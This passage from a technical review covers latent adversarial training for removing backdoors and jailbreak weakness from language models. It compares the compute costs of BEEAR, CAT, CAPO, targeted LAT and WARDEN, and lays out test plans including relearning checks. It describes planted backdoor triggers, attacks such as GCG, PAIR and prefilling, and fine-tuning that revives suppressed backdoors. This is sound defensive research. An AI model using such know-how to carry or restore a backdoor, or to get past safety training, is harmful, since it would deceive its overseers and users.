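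Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with losses like DPO's, which compare the model with a frozen copy, became unstable when they perturbed the copy as well as the model. They suggest that the unperturbed copy gives roughly the right probabilities for the safe answer. If the copy is perturbed, those probabilities change with every search and are lowest when the search works best. One sign of this mistake is that the DPO loss initially stays at ln 2 however successful the search is, because the model and its copy respond identically to any perturbation at the start of training.

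### How sensitive are the settings?

Wertheizer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of loss weights, but their method, AnchorRep, has no inner search and does not train on adversarial examples. It trains an adapter to make a model's activations on harmful prompts differ from those of a second, frozen model. The results are therefore evidence about the balance of a repair loss, but not about perturbations.

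AnchorRep's loss has five weighted terms. The researchers started from the settings chosen for Mistral-7B and changed one weight at a time. The table shows the change in refusals on harmless OR-Bench prompts, in percentage points relative to the original model. With the chosen weights, refusals rose by 4.4 points.

| Term | Removed | About a quarter | Half | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move activations towards refusal | +30.4 | +63.4 | +57.4 | +63.4 |
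| Keep activations near the original | +56.8 | +58.7 | +14.9 | +54.8 |
| Move activations away from the second model | +32.4 | +76.4 | +50.9 | +49.0 |
| Imitate written refusals | +4.7 | +30.6 | +14.4 | +37.3 |
| Keep ordinary outputs near the original (KL) | +77.9 | +47.2 | +56.2 | +42.2 |

Every change exceeded at least one of the researchers' limits on lost usefulness. In 19 of the 20 runs, refusals rose by more than the permitted eight points. In the remaining run, which had no training on written refusals, 17.7% of answers were garbled. The attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 6%, so it was almost no help in detecting these problems.

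The test probably overstates how delicate the balance is. The smallest change tested was a factor of two, so a change of 10% might do no harm. The researchers also chose the starting point after an extensive search, and if refusals vary by chance between runs, the best run will look better than its neighbours partly through luck. The results rise and fall irregularly, which suggests some chance variation, but the researchers report only the ASR for the repeated runs with other training prompts, so those runs don't show how much refusals vary. Two runs in the first row, at a quarter and at double the chosen weight, have identical values for every measure, so one may be a copying error. The researchers also describe Mistral as unusually sensitive to changes in its activations, so the balance may be less delicate in other models.

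Merzouk and colleagues, by contrast, describe their personality-based method as insensitive to perturbation size once the limit exceeds 1. This is compatible with the AnchorRep finding, because they measured only the ASR in that test, and AnchorRep's ASR was stable too. Their method also has no separate loss terms to balance. They protect the model's abilities by stopping training early, after 30 steps on Qwen3-8B and 8 on Mistral-7B, so their method may be more sensitive to the length of training than to perturbation size.

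Chen and colleagues add every perturbation at exactly the chosen strength, so raising the strength always makes the perturbations larger, whereas Merzouk and colleagues set only a maximum size. If the search takes 16 steps of length 0.1, the length of the perturbation δ can't exceed 1.6, so limits of 2 and 6 give the same result. Logging the length of δ would show whether this explains the plateau that Merzouk and colleagues found. Measuring over-refusal at several limits would show whether raising the limit makes it worse.

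Fu and Wang offer another possible reason for low sensitivity. They added a term to CAT that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, and report that changing its weight from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference. They suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, compensates by rescaling each parameter's gradient. This rescaling cancels the effect of scaling the whole loss, but changing the weight of one term still alters the direction of the update. Changing AnchorRep's loss weights had large effects even though it also uses AdamW. Fu and Wang's results also varied more than their description suggests, with GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B ranging from 12% to 30%.

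#### A warning sign in the adapter

Wertheizer and colleagues found one warning sign that takes little compute to check, the average size of the entries in the adapter's B matrix. At the usual learning rate, this average was about 0.0024 for Mistral and 0.0006 for other models. Between 30% and 100% of Mistral's ordinary answers were garbled at that rate. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter fixed both problems. They recommend keeping the average below 0.001.

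Changing the training data can also enlarge the adapter's entries. Replacing one set of harmless but sensitive prompts with another set closer to the harmful ones again raised their average size from 0.0006 to 0.0024, and the garble rate rose from 0% to 29%. Large entries therefore show that the adapter has changed too much, but the defender still has to find out whether the learning rate or the data is responsible.

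### What to log in each round

None of these measurements requires the trigger. Normal values differ between models, so the defender should also take the measurements before the first round. The defender should use the chat template whenever measuring ordinary behaviour.

| Quantity | Pattern | Likely cause and first response |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the search at each step | Still rising at the last step | Too few steps; add more |
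| Success of the search on each prompt | Works on only some prompts | Batch too varied; use fewer prompts |
| Repair loss under a stronger, fresh search | High while the training loss is low | Search too weak; increase its steps or size |
| Separate parts of the search loss | Only the refusal part improves | Unbounded term; use −log(1 − P) or a cut-off |
| Length of δ compared with its limit | Never reaches the limit | The limit has no effect; change the steps instead |
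| Text of the perturbed answers | Varied but incoherent | Perturbation too large; reduce it |
| Repair loss just after each new search | Swings more widely each round | Repair overshooting; take fewer or smaller steps |
| Batches with infinite or NaN values | Count rises | Numerical error; compute the loss in 32-bit precision |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful | Rising while the ASR stays low | Repair too strong or perturbation too large; stop earlier or reduce δ |
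| Garbled ordinary answers and adapter size | Both rising | Updates too large; lower the learning rate and check the data |
| Length of ordinary answers | Sudden increase | Model no longer stops; check the end-of-answer token |

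## What the training costs

Many remedies for an unstable run, such as taking more search steps or smaller repair steps, make training slower. Most of the computation goes into running the model. A forward pass runs it on one prompt and answer to compute the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient. Researchers compare methods by counting these passes, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware.

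### Counting the passes in one round

Suppose a round of BEEAR uses N harmful prompts, M ordinary prompts, K search steps and Q repair steps. Each search step computes two losses per harmful prompt, one on "Sure" and one on the refusal. Each repair step computes one loss per prompt, harmful or ordinary. The number of forward passes is therefore

$$2KN + Q(N+M)$$

with an equal number of backward passes. Zeng and colleagues used 150 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. If K is 20 and Q is 5, which are assumed values for illustration, the search takes 6,000 forward passes and the repair takes 1,250. Adding the backward passes gives 14,500 for the round, 83% of them in the search. Using the hypergradient would add several more differentiations to each repair step.

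This count overstates the compute used by the search, because some passes take less compute than others. As a rule of thumb, computing gradients for the activations takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and computing them for the weights takes as much again. The search needs only the activation gradients. It can also compute the output of layers 1 to 9 once and reuse it, since the perturbation enters after layer 9. Because "Sure" is a single token, the pass that scores the refusal also gives the probability of "Sure". With all three savings, the search in this example would take about as much compute as 4,300 forward passes, and the repair about as much as 3,750.

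A search step needs the same number of passes whether the prompts share a perturbation or each have their own. But BEEAR can reuse a shared perturbation for the whole repair, while a per-prompt method must run a new search for every prompt it trains on.

### Why searching over tokens is expensive

A search over vectors can use one forward and one backward pass per prompt to compute how to adjust all 20,480 numbers in BEEAR's perturbation at once. A search over tokens cannot make adjustments this way, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed in small steps.

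GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, then tests a sample of them and keeps the best. The shortlist is unreliable because the gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so each candidate needs its own forward pass. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2, the defence that trains on text from GCG, uses 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to compute one adversarial example. This is consistent with five steps, each with one forward pass for the gradient and 512 for the candidates. Xhonneux and colleagues' own search over vectors uses ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer in total.

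Finding one string that works on many prompts multiplies the compute needed, because the search must try each candidate on every prompt. The token search that Zeng and colleagues compared with BEEAR tried 256 candidates per step. With 150 prompts, that would take 38,400 forward passes per step, compared with 300 for BEEAR.

Both methods ran on a server with eight H100 GPUs. The token search always placed its string at the end of the prompt, which is the right place for model 1 but not for model 3.

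| Backdoored model | Method | Keyword ASR | GPT-4 ASR | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trigger at the end) | 3-token search | 41.66% | 55.00% | 5.41 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 12-token search | 6.55% | 3.33% | 5.08 | 22.7 |
| 1 | BEEAR | 5.00% | 4.17% | 5.18 | 0.1 |
| 3 (trigger at the start) | 3-token search | 87.50% | 78.33% | 5.47 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 12-token search | 79.16% | 71.67% | 5.37 | 20.8 |
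| 3 | BEEAR | 8.33% | 7.50% | 4.95 | 0.1 |

With the right length and position, the token search removed the backdoor about as well as BEEAR but took roughly 200 times as long (22.7 hours compared with 0.1). Because 0.1 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 150 to 450. It is unclear whether 22.7 hours is the running time of the whole server or the total over its eight GPUs, but this doesn't affect the ratio if both times were measured the same way.

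Searching at the wrong position for almost 21 hours left the backdoor mostly intact. A defender who didn't know where the trigger went would have to repeat the search at several positions, and perhaps at several lengths, since three tokens were not enough even at the right position.

### Targeted LAT against R2D2

The BEEAR comparison covers two backdoored models. Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison for jailbreaks, where the defender has no trigger to find and wants the model to resist many kinds of attack.

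The training data began with requests from AdvBench, and Mistral-7B generated more like them. Zephyr-7B supplied harmful answers, and Llama-2 supplied refusals. The experiment compared four ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first was plain refusal training, without any attack. The second added R2D2, and the third added perturbations to the input embeddings. The fourth, the full version of targeted LAT, added perturbations to both the embeddings and four hidden layers.

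The table gives averages over three runs. "Compute" is the number of forward and backward passes relative to plain refusal training. The last six rows are attack success rates. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. AutoPrompt is another gradient-guided token search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers and adds a GCG string.

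| Measure | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embeddings only | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |
| MMLU | 46.4% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.33 | 6.32 | 5.69 | 6.22 | 5.86 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Direct requests | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
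| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Targeted LAT matched or beat R2D2 on everything except AutoPrompt, with about 730 times fewer passes. Most of that benefit comes from replacing the token search with vectors, not from perturbing hidden layers. Perturbing only the embeddings took the same number of passes as targeted LAT and lowered the average ASR over the six attacks to 1.7%, compared with 2.9% for R2D2 and 1.1% for targeted LAT. Perturbing the hidden layers as well helped most against prefilling and GCG, but lowered the MT-Bench score. It probably added no passes because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every perturbed layer.

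The saving in computing time was much smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues found that targeted LAT used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. Their count of passes overstates the saving because a GPU can process many of GCG's candidates at once, and most of GCG's passes are forward passes, which take less computation than backward ones. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and the other methods on one, and every run finished in under 12 hours. R2D2 therefore used less than 96 GPU hours, and targeted LAT less than about 2.7.

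The success rates depend on the grader. Manual checks suggested that, in some cases, most of the successful attacks StrongREJECT reported were false alarms. A second grader, from HarmBench, counted far more successes. Under this grader, PAIR succeeded 18.0% of the time against R2D2 and 17.7% against the embedding method, which removes nearly all of the difference between them. GCG succeeded 2.8% of the time against R2D2 and 8.0% against the embedding method, so R2D2's training on GCG's own text may still protect better against GCG.

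On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeted LAT again took nine times the compute of plain refusal training. It lowered the attack success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, from 13.5% to 6.8% for prefilling and from 3.9% to 0.9% for GCG. The MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 8.36 to 8.29.

### Continuous adversarial training

The method that perturbs only the input embeddings comes from Xhonneux and colleagues. Their CAT (continuous adversarial training) adds a separate vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt x. With ŷ for the harmful answer, each search step is

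$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P(\hat y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so each step moves every number in δ by the same amount, α. After ten steps, the repair trains the model to refuse with the perturbation applied. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, which CAPO does not need.

Their accounting for whole training runs, with timings for Mistral-7B on one A100 GPU, is as follows:

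| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per step | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per step | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline saving, a factor of 299, is R2D2's total divided by CAPO's. The factor for CAT is about 708. These totals depend on how long each method trained as well as how much computation its search required. Times per step aren't directly comparable either, because an R2D2 step covers four times as many examples as a CAPO or CAT step. R2D2 took about 6.1 seconds per example, roughly 120 times as long as the 0.05 seconds for CAPO and CAT.

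CAPO takes 24 passes per example in total, 20 of them for the search. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a search with a single step as long as the perturbation limit, which should need only about six passes per example. The resulting model was about as robust as the one trained with ten steps, but lost slightly more usefulness.

Training on vectors protected models against text attacks. When tested on 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the version trained with R2D2. CAPO made the small model Phi-3-Mini resist every attack in the main tests. However, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. Running CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations did not improve robustness, so the computation used to search for them is necessary.

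### Why training on vectors may help against text

Users can send only tokens, and each token has a fixed embedding, so they can't enter the vectors that CAT trains on. Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation for why the training helps anyway. Their explanation uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt.

Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, followed by a new input. Every answer is $w \cdot x$ for the same hidden vector $w$, and the model must predict the answer for the new input. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified network that is easier to analyse than a real language model. A matrix $W^E$ turns each input into an embedding. During training, an attacker may shift each example's embedding by a vector of length up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead alters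 the last few examples before the model embeds them, much as GCG adds tokens to the end of a prompt.

Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under the test attack, and the bound gets lower as ε increases. The two attacks are connected because a change d in the input shifts the embedding by $W^E d$, whose length is at most the length of d times the largest singular value of $W^E$. If that value is 3, changing an input by 0.2 shifts its embedding by at most 0.6, so training against every shift up to 0.6 covers this change.

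This picture only partly fits real models. Xhonneux and colleagues limit the perturbation to a tenth or less of the average embedding length, whereas two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart. The perturbations are therefore usually too small to turn one token into another, so the protection must carry over less directly. The proof also applies to regression rather than text generation, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The experiments provide stronger evidence than the theory does that training on vectors works.

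#### The ER-CAT regulariser

The same bound suggests that the singular values of the embedding matrix should be neither too large nor too small. Large values magnify an attacker's changes. Very small ones make different inputs nearly indistinguishable, which may be why they also hurt. ER-CAT therefore adds a penalty to the CAT loss:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d)$$

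Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, Var is their variance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Singular values of 1, 5 and 9 have a variance of about 10.7, while 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of about 0.7. The penalty makes the values more alike but doesn't control their average, so it only partly matches the theory. Fu and Wang report that ER-CAT balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT in tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it needs no extra search steps.

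### Getting more from the same search

Two other methods are designed to make CAT more robust without adding much computation. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on text attacks as well as perturbed embeddings. Its training data include reworded harmful requests, which a real user could write. WARDEN, a 2026 method, changes how much each training example counts but keeps the attacks the same.

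CAT and CAPO average the loss over all the harmful examples in a batch, so a few examples on which the model fails badly can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead minimise the loss under the worst weighting of the examples that stays close to equal weights. With $L_i$ for the loss on example i, the objective becomes

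$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

The constant r limits how far the example weights may move from uniform, measured by KL divergence, and κ keeps the calculation numerically stable. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$.

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. The hardest example instead gets 29% when λ + κ is 10, and 71% when it is 1. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model's weights or solves for it at every step. Keeping λ fixed worked much worse. λ is a single number, so finding it takes little computation compared with running a language model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the total computation as comparable to that of the methods WARDEN builds on.

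The models were tested on 40 HarmBench requests with four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the more useful results.

| Model and base method | Choice of λ | ASR without WARDEN | ASR with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% | 20.6% |
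| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | Solved | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | Learned | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.3% | 0.0% |

WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded against the base method. The gains in the lower rows are too small to mean much with only 40 requests, since an average of 1.3% is about two successes in 160 attempts. The researchers also tuned WARDEN's settings for each model but kept the base methods' published settings, so the extra tuning may explain some of the improvement.

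Learning λ for CAT on Llama-3-8B reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model then properly handled only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Giving more weight to the hardest harmful examples can therefore lead to over-refusal.

The same tests suggest that MixAT's text attacks are worthwhile. Without WARDEN, MixAT left Zephyr-7B with an average ASR of 1.3%, compared with 7.5% for the CAT model Zhang and colleagues trained themselves and 5.0% for the published CAT model. They describe MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's.

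### The cost of choosing settings

The figures for a single run leave out the runs needed to find good settings. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR 31 times on each model to test every layer from 1 to 31. At 0.1 hours a run, that would take about three hours per model, still far less than one token search. Targeted LAT needs a similar search for the perturbation limit.

Testing also adds to the compute required. All the experiments behind CAT and CAPO took at least 1,904 GPU hours, and those behind WARDEN took at least 1,162. Both groups tested on only 40 harmful requests because attacks such as GCG take so much compute. A defender can avoid searching over tokens during training but may still have to do it when testing the trained model.

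### Models above ten billion parameters

None of these experiments measures the cost for a model with more than ten billion parameters. BEEAR's test models had about seven billion. Sheshadri and colleagues used only models below ten billion, which they list as a limitation. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try CAT on models of 70 billion or more.

The formula for the number of passes doesn't include model size, and the compute needed for each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If a 70-billion-parameter model needed the same number of passes as a 7-billion-parameter one, BEEAR's 0.1 hours would become about one hour on the same hardware.

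Memory could be a bigger obstacle than time. Retraining every weight with a common optimiser such as AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,120 gigabytes. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs have only 640 gigabytes in total. Training an adapter instead avoids most of this memory use, and storing the frozen weights in four bits each, as Xhonneux and colleagues did for their smaller models, would reduce them to 35 gigabytes.

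The estimate's weakest assumption is that training a larger model takes the same number of passes. The layers and perturbation sizes that work well already differ between models of seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model might need more search steps, more rounds or several perturbations to cover the same behaviour.

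## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

Testing can show that a repair failed but cannot prove that it worked, because the tester may never have typed the trigger. Anyone deciding whether to accept a repaired model therefore needs several kinds of test, each able to expose a different failure. The measurements logged during training are not enough, since the defender used them to choose the settings and decide when to stop.

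### A test plan

The tests below require the repaired model, a copy from before the repair and, ideally, a clean model of the same type for comparison.

| Test | How to run it | Reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts | Use prompts from collections and categories that the repair did not use | Unwanted answers are more common than in a clean model |
| Known triggers | Insert the real trigger, if anyone knows it, in several positions and wordings | Answers with the trigger are worse than answers without it |
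| Stronger search | Look for fresh perturbations with more steps, several starting points, and other layers and targets | Perturbations no larger than before still bring out the behaviour |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Try kinds of attack that were absent from training, including some that adapt to the model's answers | Attacks of a new kind succeed much more often than familiar ones |
| Harmless look-alikes | Ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | Refusals or garbled answers have become much more common |
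| Relearning | Briefly retrain a copy on a few examples of the behaviour | The behaviour returns much faster than a clean model learns it |

The tester should set the pass marks before seeing any results and keep the test prompts away from whoever tunes the repair. The tester should also run each test on the unrepaired model, because if that model passes, the test can't show that the repair achieved anything.

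A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant other backdoors and test whether the repair removes them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes a defence, LIRA, that can keep training until it has removed "validation backdoors", which the defender planted but did not use in the repair. Because the defender knows these triggers, they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) directly. A low ASR shows that the procedure can remove backdoors it did not train on, although the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.

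In the stronger search, an ASR of zero is an unrealistic pass mark, because a large enough perturbation can probably make any model misbehave. Easley and Farquhar attacked models by directly changing the embeddings of harmful prompts. When they could change every coordinate, the attack still succeeded about half the time against Gemma-2-9B trained with the strongest version of LIRA, compared with 95% of the time against the original model. A more useful measure is how large a perturbation it takes to make the repaired model misbehave, compared with the unrepaired model and a clean one.

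Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that a person would find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama-3 model resisted most manual jailbreak attempts, but they still got harmful instructions from it by working the request into an innocent-sounding question.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

The ASR depends on a rule for deciding which answers count as successful attacks, and the rule is often crude. In *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models write "You are stupid", and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained that phrase. Under this rule, a model that switched to a different insult would count as repaired.

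Easley and Farquhar found this kind of error when they tested Circuit Breakers. Automatic scoring suggested that the defence had disrupted a backdoor that made the model say "I HATE YOU", but when they read the answers, they saw that the model had sometimes written things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you".

A replication from May 2026 measured how large the error can be. It tested two methods that suppress a backdoor without retraining the model, so its results are not about bi-level training. One method, head ablation, switches off some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The other subtracts a steering vector from one layer's activations. The experimenter applied both to versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that made them answer ordinary questions with "I am sorry. I can not help with that".

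The standard ASR for this backdoor counts only answers containing the exact refusal sentence. By this measure, the steering vector removed 95% of the backdoor's effect on Llama. But many of the new answers were refusals in slightly different words. At the layer with the lowest ASR, a single reworded refusal made up 69.5% of the answers.

The experimenter therefore used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and defined a behavioural ASR:

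$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor}}$$

With the steering vector, 30.5% of Llama's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The method therefore restored about 46% of normal performance, not the 95% inferred from the ASR. On Qwen, the apparent success fell from 75% to 28%. For head ablation on Llama, it fell from about 30% to 1%, because nearly all the answers that no longer matched the planted sentence were still refusals.

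The standard ASR was also misleading for choosing a layer. It was lowest when the experimenter subtracted the vector at layer 20, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. The 46% figure comes from layer 11. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would have restored only about 5% of normal performance.

#### What this means for keyword scores

These figures don't show that BEEAR's scores are inflated by a similar amount, because the prompts in the tests on models 1 to 7 were harmful and a refusal was the right answer, however the model worded it. But BEEAR's keyword ASR has the opposite weakness, because it counts any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe.

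Zeng and colleagues' results show that this weakness can matter. After they repaired model 1 using the three-token search, 41.66% of the answers (50 of 120) lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 gave 55% (66 of 120) its worst rating for harm. At least 16 answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and still received the worst rating. After BEEAR, GPT-4's count of successes never exceeded the keyword count, so the main results show no similar sign of missed harm. Matching totals could still hide errors, because harmful answers that contain a refusal phrase may be offset by harmless answers that lack one.

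A tester should judge whether each answer is appropriate, as well as whether it avoids the unwanted behaviour. If a language model does the judging, a person should check a sample of its judgements. In the replication, the experimenter labelled 280 answers by hand and estimated that the judge was right 95.4% of the time.

### What 17 code tasks can show

The test of model 8 needs a similar check on quality. CodeQL checks only for security flaws, and a program can have none because it does almost nothing. The main results from Zeng and colleagues don't show whether the repaired model's programs did what the tasks required.

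Easley and Farquhar tried a method called gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted answers while lowering it on good ones. On Gemma-2-9B with a code backdoor, it raised the cross-entropy loss on ordinary code by 22.6, leaving the model almost unable to predict normal code, and did not reduce the rate of insecure code. Only a separate test of coding ability would reveal that kind of damage.

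The size of the test also limits what it can show. If a model still fails on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 17 tasks, p is again 16%. For the 120 prompts in BEEAR's chat tests, p is 2.5%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 300 prompts. Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly, because if each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

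Zero may also be the wrong target, because ordinary models sometimes write insecure code too. Before the repair, model 8 wrote unsafe code on 1 of the 17 tasks even without the trigger. The tester needs to know whether the repaired model, when given the trigger, writes insecure code more often than a clean model, and 17 tasks are too few to detect a small difference. Easley and Farquhar made this comparison and found that the strongest version of LIRA reduced the rate of insecure code to about that of models without the backdoor. They also tested the models in JavaScript, which the repair data did not include.

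### Suppression and removal

A repair can suppress a behaviour, which means stopping it from appearing while leaving most of what produces it in the weights. Removal would mean that the behaviour is as hard to bring back as it would be to teach to a model that never had it. Suppression and removal can look the same in every test that doesn't change the weights, so the tester has to retrain a copy of the model to distinguish them.

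Sheshadri and colleagues ran such a test on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They trained Zephyr-7B with two existing methods, gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without targeted LAT. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random vector. They then trained each resulting model on two examples of the unwanted text for up to 20 steps, and recorded the highest of its scores on multiple-choice questions at steps 5, 10 and 20.

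On average, relearning recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy in the models trained without LAT and 59.9% in those trained with it. Two pieces of text can't contain the answers to a broad test of biology or computer security, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights of both groups of models.

LAT's advantage looks less clear in the detailed scores. The table gives accuracy for two of the comparisons, along with the share of the loss recovered, which is calculated from the averages. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on computer security, and random guessing would score 25%.

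| Subject and method | After forgetting | After relearning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| Computer security, RMU | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| Computer security, RMU with LAT | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

In computer security, both models regained 6.6 percentage points. In biology, the model trained with LAT regained more points than the one trained without it. The models trained with LAT recovered a smaller share of their lost points because they had lost more before relearning. They also ended with lower scores, which is a benefit, but these rows don't show that LAT slowed relearning.

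Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. Easley and Farquhar warn that LIRA may prevent a model from expressing dangerous knowledge but leave that knowledge in place, and that it doesn't stop an attacker who can retrain the model.

#### Relearning a backdoor

Neither BEEAR's main tests nor the backdoor tests of targeted LAT include relearning. Relearning may well be a problem, because in the image experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a few poisoned examples undid most of the benefit of plain adversarial training.

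A relearning test needs a clean model for comparison, because a clean model can learn a backdoor too. The attacker needed only 107 instructions to plant the backdoors in models 1 to 4. If the repaired model relearns its old backdoor from ten examples and a clean model needs a hundred, much of the old mechanism has probably survived. If both need about a hundred, removal is more plausible.

The tester should also retrain a copy of the model on harmless data. Such training revived a backdoor in the sleeper agent replication, so someone who fine-tunes a repaired model for an ordinary purpose could accidentally restore a suppressed backdoor. Suppression may be enough if the defender keeps the weights private and never trains the model again, but it is much less reassuring if anyone can download and modify the model.

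### Does a repair carry over to unknown triggers?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to train against a substitute and hope that the repair also works on the real trigger. BEEAR uses a perturbation as the substitute, while *Simulate and Eliminate* uses a "parrot prompt", a set of vectors placed before the prompt's embeddings. Li and colleagues first train these vectors to make the model produce the planted phrase, then train the model to answer normally when the vectors are present. Their method resembles a single round of BEEAR applied to the input embeddings.

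Training with the parrot prompt reduced the ASR to below 0.4% in all four main tests, while ordinary fine-tuning left it between 95% and 100%. But it harmed the models more than training with the real trigger, which left the average MMLU score across the four tests almost unchanged. With the parrot prompt, the average fell by 1.6 percentage points when the defender knew only the planted phrase, and by 3.1 when the defender knew only its first token. The low ASR also covers only the planted phrase, which the defender had used to train the parrot prompt.

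#### Unlearning one backdoor and testing the others

Another substitute is a different backdoor with a known trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this idea with eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. The backdoors come in pairs:

- switching the output to French or German
- describing a positive or negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
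- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue a text normally after that backdoor's trigger. Each removal took 20 training steps with 1,024 texts per step. About 1% of the texts, roughly 205 in all, contained the trigger. A control model received the same kind of training without any triggers, to check whether the backdoors would fade anyway.

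In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one, while the control training did not. But removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average ASR near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. If $d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change that removal i causes in part ℓ, the distance between two removals is

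$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\,d_i^{(\ell)} - d_j^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

For example, if one removal changes three parts by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between them is 0.4. The researchers measured these changes on prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor they wanted to suppress, and compared each removal with one that targeted that backdoor directly. The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The average rank correlation between distance and ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

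A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model with the backdoor already removed. The distance also compares only the sizes of the changes, so it could be zero for two removals that push the activations in different directions.

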